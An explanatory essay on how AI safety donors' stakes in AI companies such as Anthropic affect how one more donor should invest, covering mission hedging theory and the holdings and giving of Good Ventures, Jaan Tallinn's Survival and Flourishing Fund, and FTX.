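# AI safety funders' stakes in AI companies, and how one more donor should invest

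## Why other donors' shares matter to one more donor

AI safety philanthropy funds work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. It pays for research into making AI systems behave as people intend, policy work on how governments and companies should handle these systems, and training for people to do either. A small number of very rich donors supply most of the money. Many of them own shares in the companies that build the most capable AI systems, above all Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

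A share is part-ownership of a company, so its owner gets richer or poorer as its price changes. A donor's exposure is how much their wealth rises or falls with a given share price, or with AI companies generally. A founder whose whole fortune is in one AI company has a lot of exposure. A retired teacher with government bonds has almost none, and someone with an ordinary stock-market fund probably has more than they think, because large technology companies make up much of the market.

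Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gives largely on the advice of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, invested early in Anthropic and funds AI safety organisations. The crypto exchange FTX, under Sam Bankman-Fried, also bought into Anthropic early, and its collapse in 2022 ended a large programme of grants. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put at $112 billion at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026. Two days after the listing, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put employees' shares at an estimated $232 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls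 OpenAI, owns a large stake in it. The new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is to receive 5% of Anthropic's shares.

How much of this new wealth will reach AI safety is uncertain. The philosopher Peter Singer told KSL that he sees it as a chance to reduce extreme poverty, and supporters of other causes hope for a share too. Still, the donors who do fund work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI can be thought of as one group, the field, with one total to spend. One more donor with, say, $1 million would not noticeably change that total. Economists would call this person the marginal donor.

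One more donor to AI safety has reason to care what the other donors invest in, because their fortunes rise and fall together and are tied to AI, the technology whose risks concern them. Donors to most other kinds of charity, such as food banks, have no such reason.

### Mission hedging

A charity that opposes an industry usually either refuses to own the industry's shares or puts up a "firewall", which means that its money managers seek the best return and ignore the charity's purpose. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), a Federal Reserve working paper by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, proposes that the charity should sometimes own more of these shares than an ordinary investor would. She called this mission hedging, which means investing so as to have more money in the scenarios where the cause needs it more.

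*Mission insurance* (2019), an American Economic Association article based on an interview, explains the idea with tobacco. Suppose an anti-smoking foundation owns shares in a tobacco company. If the company gets advertising laws weakened, its share price rises, and the foundation has more to spend just when it has more smoking to fight. If the company goes bankrupt, the foundation loses its investment when it has little left to do.

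Roth Tran worked this out in a model of one foundation that wants to reduce a harmful activity. The foundation first divides its endowment among investments. A shock then changes both the amount of the activity and the returns on the investments, and the foundation spends all its money on reducing the harm. Tilting its portfolio towards the firm causing the harm helps only if an extra dollar achieves more when the activity is higher. She gives two ways that can happen. Each increase in the activity may do more damage than the last, as when a species is barely affected by losing its first acres of habitat but cannot survive losing the last. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem, as with an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit and so helps more people when more people smoke.

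A foundation that mission hedges deliberately gives up some diversification, so one firm's bad luck can hurt it more. It must also weigh the expected return on the shares, the risk that its own donors will object, its managers' distaste for holding the shares, and the chance that buying them helps the firm. Roth Tran found little reason to worry about helping the firm. She cites a model by Heinkel and colleagues in which environmentally minded investors had to account for at least a fifth of the investment in a polluting firm before their refusal to hold it made the firm clean up. Objecting donors would not be a problem for most private foundations either, since 64% of the American ones took no donations in 2011. She still concluded that each foundation has to judge its own case, and in the interview with the AEA she said that she was not arguing against divestment in general.

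Hauke Hillebrandt's *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (2018), posted on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, extended the argument to other causes, including AI. In his climate change example, a $1 million endowment invested in fossil fuels earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. That averages less than the $50,000 a diversified portfolio would earn in either case. But he assumes that $1,000 buys ten years of healthy life if warming is mild and a hundred if it is severe. The fossil-fuel portfolio therefore buys more healthy years on average, 3,050 against 2,750, even though it earns less.

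For AI, he suggested that a worried donor buy shares in technology companies and give the profits to groups working on the risks. He thought this would work best if AI improved gradually, so that shareholders had time to sell their shares and spend the money. He also warned that donations might not keep becoming more valuable as the problem grows, because beyond some point it may be too late to do anything useful.

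Three years later, readers of Hillebrandt's post tried to quantify the case for AI mission hedging. In July 2021 Jonas Vollmer assumed that AI companies would return 20% a year for ten years if powerful AI came soon, and less than the world market if it did not, and that money would be ten times as useful in the first case. On those assumptions, holding an AI portfolio did as much good as earning an extra 2% a year. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charitable ends, answered that the model ignored the greater swings in the price of AI shares. Swings slow the growth of savings, since an investor who loses half has to double what is left to recover. With that correction, the advantage became a loss of 1.1% a year. If money were a hundred times as useful when powerful AI came soon, however, the advantage came to 24%. Vollmer replied that a donor could deal with the extra risk by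 holding fewer shares overall, and the dispute stayed open. The exchange shows how much the case for AI mission hedging depends on a guess about how much more a dollar is worth when AI moves fast.

### The need effect and the crowding effect

Vollmer's factor of ten combines two opposing effects. The need effect is that rapid AI progress may make a safety dollar more valuable, because there is more danger and less time to deal with it. The crowding effect is that rapid progress is also likely to raise the price of AI shares, which makes other safety donors richer. They can then fund the best projects themselves, leaving weaker ones for the next donor. Roth Tran's model leaves out the crowding effect because its foundation is the only one spending money on the problem.

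Suppose there are two equally likely futures, simplified to a fast world with rapid AI progress and a slow world without it. The field would have $5 billion to spend in the fast world and $1 billion in the slow one. One more donor, with $1 million, could buy AI shares and end up with $1.8 million in the fast world and $200,000 in the slow one. Or she could buy something unconnected with AI and have about $1 million in both. Either way, she would have about $1 million on average.

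In the slow world, the field's $1 billion funds the most promising safety projects and then runs out, so the donor's grant funds the next one on the list. In the fast world, the field has $5 billion and funds many more projects, so the next one is worse. But the fast world is also more dangerous, so a project of the same quality prevents more harm there. The AI shares bring the donor most of her money in the fast world, so they are the better choice only if the worse project there still does more good than the better project in the slow world.

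So the answer depends on how much greater the need is in the fast world and how quickly the projects get worse as the money grows. Both are hard to estimate, and the need may not even be greater in the fast world. Dickens, in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might be the crucial one. If powerful AI is far off, somebody else would probably draw the same idea later anyway, so each draw matters more when it is close. He also gives the opposite argument, that if AI arrives too soon for anyone to finish the necessary research, extra money may achieve less in the fast world, even before counting other donors' money.

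Other donors' shares crowd out the marginal donor's giving only to the extent that those donors spend the money on safety. KSL reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told the outlet that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The marginal donor's decision therefore depends on how much the field will spend on safety in each world, which may be much less than its members own.

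An early discussion of this problem appears in the comments on Hillebrandt's post. One reader asked whether some problems attract more funding as they get worse, and whether donors should therefore look for investments that rise when the problem grows but the funding does not. Hillebrandt raised the idea of betting against whatever one's favourite charity holds in its endowment. He recalled that the philosopher William MacAskill had made a similar suggestion about Facebook shares, on which Open Philanthropy's money then largely depended.

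Dickens made the remark most relevant to AI on 31 July 2021, in an addition to a comment under Hillebrandt's post. He thought AI mission hedging "less likely" to be worthwhile at the margin because effective altruists already tended to put more of their money into AI-related companies than those companies' share of the world market. He attributed this to a general taste for technology shares, and his only evidence was his own impression. Hillebrandt agreed the same day that the movement's resources leaned towards American technology. Dickens still suggested investing in companies that would gain from AI and that other donors did not already own in quantity. With some hesitation, he named Nvidia over Google or Tesla, an example that is now dated, though his reasoning still holds.

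*When to diversify?*, a forum post published after the FTX exchange collapsed, treats the loss from holding the same investments as other donors as a negative return, to be weighed alongside the ordinary financial return when choosing an investment. In one of its examples, 30% of all the money devoted to effective giving is invested in a single risky company. In another, a donor concerned only with AI risk might reasonably keep a fifth of their portfolio in AI shares because of the need effect. The post's general advice is that donors keep their investments as uncorrelated as they reasonably can with the movement's total holdings. Both the overlap with other donors and the need effect apply to an AI safety donor, but the post covers them in separate examples and doesn't weigh one against the other.

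The two worlds may also leave out a third, in which AI goes badly and AI shares crash along with everything else. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a short question on the same forum, raises this possibility. Donors with AI holdings would then have little money when it was needed most. The post mentions the usual reply, that a crash in AI shares would more probably mean the technology had disappointed, but rejects it by citing the technical evidence without going into detail. Both kinds of crash are possible, and they call for opposite investments.

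### The field's portfolio and the donor's

Whether the field is hedged is a separate question from what one more donor should do, though people often confuse the two. The field is hedged if its total money is spread across the fast and slow worlds so that an extra dollar achieves the same in both. Nobody chooses that spread, because Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Anthropic founders and the other funders each decide only about their own shares.

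The marginal donor can take that total as given. If the field is already hedged, owning AI shares makes no difference to her mission, and she can decide on ordinary grounds such as return, risk and tax. If the field has too little in AI, she should lean towards it. If it has too much, she should lean away, even to well below the share that would be ideal for the field. Suppose the field ought to hold 40% of its money in AI companies but holds 90%. A small donor would then do more good by holding no AI shares than by holding 40%, because only the total matters and it already has too much in AI.

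Dickens made the same distinction in 2022 between the best eventual allocation and the best use of the next dollar. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not mission hedge at the margin, mostly because he expected a diversified portfolio, enlarged with borrowed money, to earn enough more to outweigh the benefit of the hedge. That reason does not depend on what other donors hold, so his conclusion could hold even if the field had too little invested in AI. The marginal donor could also give the $1 million away now, before she learns which world she is in, instead of investing it.

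## Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety work, and most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures, which the couple started in 2011, holds much of that money but has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient's staff look for projects and recommend grants. A rise in AI share prices therefore makes the couple or their foundation richer first. The gains reach a safety group only if they then decide to give more and Coefficient finds something worth funding.

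Moskovitz's wealth began with his shares in Facebook, now Meta, and in 2008 he co-founded Asana, which makes project management software. In *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, a *Fortune* profile, Coacci (2025) put his fortune at $10 billion, with another $10 billion already in the foundation. She valued all of Asana at $3 billion, so most of his personal fortune must lie elsewhere. How much of it is still in Meta is unclear. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Bloomberg removed his Meta shares from its estimate of his wealth in May 2025 because recent filings no longer confirmed how many he owned, which cut the estimate by about $18 billion.

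### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, estimates that he invested $20 million to $50 million and owns 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, which would have been worth $3 billion to $9 billion at Anthropic's January 2026 valuation of $350 billion. The stock-market listing in November may not have revealed the size of his stake, since American rules generally require a company to name only its directors, its top executives and holders of more than 5%.

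Comparing Moskovitz's stake with the co-founders' gives a rough value at the listing price. KSL's figure of $112 billion for 80% of the co-founders' equity implies that all their shares were worth $140 billion. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* cited a *Forbes* estimate that each of the seven owned about 1.8% of the company, or 12.6% together. If Moskovitz owned 0.8% to 2.5% at about the same time, his stake was between a sixteenth and a fifth of theirs, or roughly $9 billion to $28 billion at the listing price. Later share issues would have diluted both stakes about equally, but the estimate would be wrong if either he or the co-founders have sold many shares.

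Coacci also reported that the couple had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle "to reinvest its returns". She didn't name the vehicle or say when the transfer happened. Longterm Wiki dates it to November 2025, the month her article appeared, so the wiki may have taken the date from the press. The date matters because Anthropic's value was rising fast. At the January 2026 valuation, $500 million was about a seventh of 1% of the company. At an earlier, lower valuation, it would have been a larger share, which would be worth more now.

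Money in a nonprofit must eventually go to charitable purposes, but not necessarily to AI safety. A plan to reinvest the returns suggests that the couple did not intend to spend the money at once. Moskovitz presumably still owns the rest of the Anthropic stake himself, and can keep it or give it away.

### What the foundation owns

The foundation's own investments are partly public, because American foundations must file a yearly tax return. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to 30 June 2023 lists its shares by name. The foundation had $5.86 billion in assets, including $2.41 billion in shares. Its five largest holdings were Microsoft ($281 million), the chip designer Nvidia ($278 million), the chip manufacturer TSMC ($226 million), Alphabet, which owns Google ($193 million), and ASML, whose machines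 TSMC uses to make advanced chips ($135 million). Together they made up 46% of the shares and 19% of all assets. Adding Amazon and ten smaller chip, chip-design and networking companies brings the total to about $1.5 billion, or a quarter of all assets.

Somebody had chosen to own the companies that make and use AI chips. Apple, then the most valuable company in the world, accounted for only $7 million of the holdings, much less than it would in an ordinary index fund of the same size.

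That year the foundation paid Value Aligned Research Advisors $1.6 million, about 60% of its investment management fees. The iter.ca blog post *What is Value Aligned Research Advisors?* describes a little-known fund in Princeton, New Jersey, with about $9.94 billion under management. The firm has to publish its holdings in listed companies, but outsiders can't tell how much of them belongs to Good Ventures, or whether the firm chose the foundation's chip shares.

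The foundation gave no reason for the tilt. Another early Anthropic investor has described Moskovitz's policy as much like his own, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Such a policy would work as a mission hedge even if the motive were simply that AI shares looked cheap. The motive matters little to the marginal donor, because either way this part of the field has more money when AI companies do well.

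Neither Meta nor Anthropic was on the list. Anthropic could be part of the $1.02 billion of private equity and venture capital that the foundation did not itemise. The foundation labelled another $62 million only as "hedging", which could be ordinary protection against falling markets.

Meta is probably absent from the foundation's holdings because the foundation tends to sell the shares it is given. In June 2023 Moskovitz gave it $1.91 billion, nearly all in listed securities, though its tax return doesn't name the company. The foundation appears to have sold most of them within two weeks. It reported a taxable gain of $1.78 billion on listed securities that year, twice the value of all the shares it had owned at the start, so much of the gain must have come from the new gift. If this is typical, the foundation turns Moskovitz's concentrated holdings into a broader portfolio, though one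 that leans heavily towards AI.

### When Meta fell in 2022

ProPublica's database entry *Good Ventures Foundation* collects the foundation's tax returns since 2013. The table shows some of the entry's figures alongside Meta's closing share price on the last trading day of each June.

| Year to June | Meta share price | New gifts to the foundation | Foundation's assets at year end | Charitable payouts |
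|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $193 | $552 million | $2.11 billion | $106 million |
| 2020 | $227 | $1.02 billion | $3.34 billion | $151 million |
| 2021 | $348 | $270 million | $4.38 billion | $168 million |
| 2022 | $161 | $170 million | $4.00 billion | $344 million |
| 2023 | $287 | $1.91 billion | $5.86 billion | $338 million |
| 2024 | $504 | $801 million | $7.94 billion | $377 million |

Meta lost more than half its value in the year to June 2022 and kept falling until November. The foundation still doubled its payouts that year. After adjusting for new gifts and spending, its investments lost only about 5%, so it probably held little Meta stock by then. Moskovitz's own fortune would have taken most of the loss on Meta stock. His giving to the foundation fell to its lowest level since 2013, but the foundation had enough saved to carry on.

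The couple's advisers instead scaled back the planned growth in giving. In late 2021 Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health. In July 2022, after the markets fell, it reduced the figure to $350 million, still more than in 2021. This example concerns global health. The effect of the market fall on AI safety giving is harder to judge because FTX collapsed that November.

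The recovery was just as slow to affect payouts. Meta's share price tripled between June 2022 and June 2024, and Moskovitz gave the foundation $2.7 billion over those two years, but payouts rose by about a tenth.

### How slowly gains become grants

Part of the reason is that foundations are set up to spend slowly. American law requires a private foundation to distribute about 5% of its investments each year, and gives it until the end of the following year to do so. A foundation that spends only the minimum makes about five cents more in grants each year for every extra dollar of assets.

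Good Ventures gives away more than the law requires. For the year to June 2023 it had to distribute $197 million but distributed $338 million. It had also built up $271 million in credit from earlier overpayments, which it could count towards future years. It could therefore have spent less even as its assets grew, so how its payouts respond to share prices depends mostly on the couple's decisions rather than the law.

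In the year to June 2024 the foundation's investments earned about $1.7 billion, or 30% of its assets at the start of that year. Its payouts rose by $40 million in the same year, a little over two cents for each dollar gained. One year is weak evidence, since foundations often commit money years before they pay it, but it suggests that a rise in the value of AI shares does not quickly lead to more grants.

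If the AI-related shares in the June 2023 portfolio, worth about $1.5 billion, had doubled in value and the foundation had given away 5% of the gain each year, its giving across all causes would have risen by about $75 million a year. If a quarter of that had gone to AI safety, a share I chose only for illustration, safety groups would have received about $19 million more a year.

The Anthropic stake could matter far more. If it was worth $9 billion, the bottom of the range, and its value doubled, paying out 5% of the gain each year would add $450 million in annual grants, including about $110 million for safety on the same assumption. But no payout rule covers shares Moskovitz owns himself, so he could give nothing from them for years.

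Most of the gains should reach some charity within the couple's lifetimes. Moskovitz and Tuna plan to spend most of the foundation's money before they die, according to the Wikipedia article *Good Ventures*. They were 41 and 40 when Coacci profiled them, so the spending could take decades. If AI advances quickly, the years when safety money matters most might be over long before they finish.

The couple have begun to give much faster. Coacci reported that they had donated more than $600 million in 2025 by early November. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview with Alexander Berger published in September, that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, out of $7 billion over its whole history. Berger said that it had already spent more than twice as much that year as in all of 2025.

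This could be the delayed effect of several good years for technology shares. The couple may also now think AI is moving quickly and want to spend sooner, or other donors may be supplying more of the money. Smith gives no breakdown by donor, and the three explanations have different implications for how one more donor should invest. If the couple are responding to AI progress itself, their grants would rise in the fast world even if their shares didn't.

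It is also unclear how much of the $2 billion will go to AI safety, because the total covers global health, farm animals and other causes. The foundation's payouts in the table also include other causes, so we can't get a yearly figure for safety grants from either. Individual grants give some idea of the scale. In the year to June 2023 the foundation paid $9.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. That is almost a tenth of everything the foundation paid out in the year to June 2024.

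### An adviser to other donors

Coefficient has been trying to become less dependent on Good Ventures. When it changed its name in November 2025, it set up separate funds that outside donors can join, for causes such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare. On its website, it seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer, which it funds, that donors other than Good Ventures had given over $300 million to global health and wellbeing through it in recent years.

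Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. Berger told him that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient's potential donors would give.

If Anthropic's staff give through Coefficient, their money and Moskovitz's will tend to rise together, and the same advisers will spend both. The crowding effect would then be strongest for a marginal donor who also relies on Coefficient's judgement. Coefficient acknowledged part of this problem in October 2025, when it wrote that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other funders to correct its blind spots.

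Donors who share Coefficient as an adviser can still make different funding decisions. Good Ventures has declined to fund some work that Coefficient's staff wanted to explore, including research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Other donors can fund such work through Coefficient.

New donors may also change how much Good Ventures gives to AI safety. Suppose it plans to give $100 million, and Anthropic employees then add $60 million. If Good Ventures responds by moving $30 million to malaria, safety groups gain only $30 million. If it instead matches the employees' donations, safety groups gain $120 million. Good Ventures has not said publicly which it would do, so the marginal donor would have to guess.

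## Jaan Tallinn and FTX, two early investors in Anthropic

Moskovitz was one of several donors to AI safety who bought into Anthropic early. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, a $124 million investment that Anthropic announced in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led the second, when Anthropic had about 40 employees, and Tallinn invested again. Both men were funding AI safety work by then, and the shares have since become very valuable. Tallinn still has a large stake and gives away tens of millions of dollars a year. After FTX collapsed, the people winding it up sold its shares to repay customers.

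### Why Tallinn invests in AI companies

According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn has put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including Anthropic and DeepMind. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", so that AI companies would have investors who worried about safety. By the 2023 interview, he thought the plan had failed. He complained that people who were worried in private were avoiding any public step to address the problem.

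He has since defended his shares on other grounds. In an online discussion with critics of Anthropic's early backers, he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that his giving rises and falls with his net worth, and that it is needed more if AI progresses faster. Together these points make the case for mission hedging. He left out the crowding effect, although he remarked that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, follow much the same policy.

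Tallinn also argued that his investment had not sped up AI, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thought venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start in most alternative histories. One critic answered that Anthropic would have had a harder time without him and Moskovitz, especially if people worried about AI had refused to support it. Tallinn replied that it would have raised as much, perhaps on better terms, but acknowledged that sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit.

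Neither side can prove what would have happened. But Roth Tran's reassurance was that owning an objectionable firm's shares does little to help it, and that applies less well here because the $124 million went to Anthropic itself. Someone who buys shares on the stock market usually pays another investor.

Another critic, the computer scientist Wei Dai, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn said that the same worry had made him hesitate at the time, but that a world in which he had declined didn't seem obviously better to him.

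The weakness Tallinn conceded most readily was that he could not easily sell his shares. Shares in a start-up have no public market, so their owner can hold a valuable stake but have little cash to give. When someone asked whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic yet, he answered that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy, and that his policy would not work well if AI arrived very soon. This is a problem for a hedge, because he would have the least time to sell if AI arrived quickly. The stock-market listing should help once existing shareholders may sell, but a grant in 2027 would come too late for research that needed funding in 2025.

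### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

About half of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019. The fund runs the process for choosing grants, and he supplies most of the money. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes this process. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant as its funding grew, then revised their estimates after discussion. Tallinn specified in a similar way how far he would defer to each evaluator. Software combined these inputs into suggested grants, and he made some final adjustments.

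Under this method, each additional dollar an applicant receives counts for less as its grant grows, and the total is flexible. The fund expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.3 million. The total can therefore rise because the evaluators like the applications, even if Tallinn is no richer.

The table shows the total of the fund's rounds for each year. The figures up to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2026 figure is the sum of the grants the fund had listed by 21 November, so it may be incomplete.

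| Year | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | One round late in the year |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two rounds, with $9.6 million organised by another programme, Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | A main round, and $4.1 million for hardware safeguards |
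| 2025 | $34.3 million | One round, with $9.7 million in matching pledges |
| 2026 | $63 million | $34 million from Tallinn, with $9 million in matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz |

Another count of the fund's grants gives $16 million for 2022 and $41 million for 2024. The higher figure for 2024 probably includes grants from the fund's Initiative Committee, which that year began making grants without waiting for applications. By either count the fund gave more in 2024 than in 2022, but its giving has grown unevenly.

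Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about $29 million, or 86%, went to AI that year and $2.5 million to biosecurity. The rest went to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. The 2026 list also includes longevity research and a project on animal communication, so not all of the $63 million is safety funding.

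### What cryptocurrency prices had to do with it

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving, in each of the five years to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether. Ether is the currency of the Ethereum network, and he had invested in it early.

In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so he owed about $14.4 million. He reported giving $22 million (*Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, 2022). In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. He reported $51 million in grants (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, 2025). Both totals include money he gave outside the fund. His minimum almost tripled in three years, and the formula did not include Anthropic's value.

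Using the year's lowest price meant that Tallinn did not have to give based on a brief peak. According to Fortune's *Price of Ethereum* (2026), ether came close to $5,000 in August 2025, when 20,000 of it would have been worth nearly $100 million, and fell sharply in early 2026. The rule protected safety groups less, since a 60% fall in the lowest price would have cut his obligation by 60%.

Tallinn gave more than the minimum in both years, so the price of ether did not determine the total. But when asked why the fund's grants weren't larger, he cited cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of selling his other investments. So his grants over those five years probably followed the price of ether more closely than the value of Anthropic. The amount a donor can spend may depend on different prices than his total wealth does.

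Tallinn's pledge ended with 2024, but he has kept giving. In 2025 a reader asked him whether he had a plan to spend down his money, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. He said he didn't, because he was very unsure when it would come, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". If one of the field's most experienced donors struggles to find enough good uses for his money, lack of money may not be what holds the field back.

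### The 2026 round

Tallinn contributed about $34 million to the fund's main round in both 2025 and 2026, although Anthropic had become several times more valuable. The fall in ether's price may have offset his gains on Anthropic, or he may have been unable to sell enough Anthropic shares. The evaluators may also have seen no reason to recommend more. He could have increased his giving outside the fund, so the round alone is not enough to tell how he responds to a rise in Anthropic's price.

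The fund's total grew because Moskovitz joined. Tallinn is the only source on the 2025 grants list, while Moskovitz supplied nearly half the money in 2026. The two often funded the same groups. Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour by AI systems, received $482,000 from Tallinn and $1.36 million from Moskovitz. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, they are also among the first backers of a new fund that Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, announced in 2026. Part of the money from two of the field's largest pools now passes through the same evaluators, so donors who follow the evaluators' advice face the same crowding as those who rely on Coefficient.

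Since 2025 the fund has also made some of its awards as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if others give too. In 2026 METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, received $775,000 outright and a matching pledge of up to $1.43 million. If the match is one to one, a donor who gives METR $100,000 brings it another $100,000 from Tallinn. But if other donors would have claimed the whole pledge anyway, the gift adds only the donor's own $100,000.

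### FTX's stake and the Future Fund

FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, paid about $500 million for their Anthropic shares in 2021 and 2022. The Ukrainian finance site Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026) puts the original stake at 13.56% of the company. The shares carried no votes. Bankman-Fried was then worth an estimated $24 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, a repost of a press report from the week of the listing. The purchase came to about 2% of his wealth. Most of the rest depended on cryptocurrency, as did his ability to give.

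He gave to AI safety mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which started in early 2022 and paid for work on threats to humanity's long-term future. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, another post on the effective altruism forum, estimated that the fund had awarded $150 million to $200 million, eight to eleven times what Tallinn's fund distributed in all of 2022. But several of the larger grants went to bioscience firms, and the commenter gave no total for AI safety.

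In November 2022 a rush of withdrawals revealed an $8 billion shortfall in FTX's customer accounts. Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to buy property, make political donations and invest in start-ups, including Anthropic. A year later a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried still argues that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone, and in September 2026 he cited the Anthropic shares in an appeal to the Supreme Court. Kaplan had already compared him to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins.

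FTX's collapse ended the Future Fund and threatened money it had already paid out. A bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes recover payments it made before it failed, and the commenter thought unspent grants were most at risk. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, voluntarily returned some of its grant money. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, repaid money under a settlement. Groups that had counted FTX's grants as income had to treat some of that money as a possible debt.

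OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Investors soon began to pay far more for AI companies, and safety groups had more to worry about. A solvent safety donor's stake in Anthropic would have started to become useful around then.

### What the shares sold for, and what they would be worth

The bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in two parts in 2024. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* lists some of the 24 buyers in the first sale. ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi investment company, agreed to pay $500 million for 16.6 million shares. The trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, spent $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity spent $50 million.

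iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas* (2026), from a Spanish-language business site, gives the exact numbers. FTX sold about 29.47 million shares for $884.1 million, and then about 15 million more for $452 million. That makes 44.54 million shares for $1.336 billion, or $30 each.

In September 2026 Anthropic split each share into ten, so FTX's holding would now be 445.4 million shares and its sale price $3 a share. Before the listing Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78. The stake would have been worth:

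- 445.4 million × $78 = $34.7 billion at the top of that range
- 445.4 million × $97.17 = $43.3 billion at the close of the first day's trading

The second figure is about 32 times what the administrators received. The calculation already accounts for later dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage when a company issues new shares, although Minfin warns that it doesn't. It multiplies the share price by the number of shares owned, which dilution doesn't reduce. FTX's stake would have fallen to about 2.5% of the company, fully diluted (counting all existing shares plus those owed under options and staff awards). Minfin also warns, correctly, that a real owner might have owed tax, might not have been free to sell yet, and would probably have pushed the price down by selling so much at once.

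The administrators had a duty to raise cash for people who had lost their savings, and they sold the Anthropic shares for more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. In October 2024 a court approved a plan to distribute between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion to customers and other creditors, with 8% to 9% of it coming from the shares. FTX expected most customers to get at least 118% of their claims, valued in dollars at November 2022 prices. Prices had since risen, so many who had held cryptocurrency still got less than their holdings would have been worth.

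AI safety groups would probably have received nothing even if the administrators had kept the shares, because creditors would still have had the first claim on them and Bankman-Fried was in prison.

### From a share price to a grant

FTX's 13.56% of Anthropic would have been one of the largest items in a mid-2022 estimate of the field's exposure to AI that added up its donors' shares. At the first-day close, that stake would have been worth more than twice the $20 billion that Coacci reported for Moskovitz's fortune and Good Ventures together. But the gains went to the stake's buyers, including the Abu Dhabi investors, Jane Street and Fidelity's funds, who had no particular reason to spend them on AI safety.

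A more careful estimate would reduce each stake to account for the chance that its owner goes bankrupt, the part the owner can't sell in time, and the part that will go to things other than safety. As an illustration, if the owner of a $10 billion stake has a 90% chance of staying solvent, can sell half of it before the money is needed, and would give a fifth of the proceeds to safety, the stake would supply $900 million for safety on average.

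The percentages can also differ between the fast and slow worlds. If AI moves so quickly that the owner can sell only a quarter of the shares in time, the same stake provides $450 million. The field's money would then grow less in the fast world than AI share prices suggest, which would give the marginal donor more reason to own assets she could sell quickly in that world.

Bankman-Fried's Anthropic stake would have been a good hedge, but losses elsewhere in his business meant he could not keep it. FTX is an extreme case because it stole from its customers, but an honest donor who borrows heavily to invest could also be forced to sell when prices fall, and might miss the recovery. The chance of this depends on everything the donor owns and owes.

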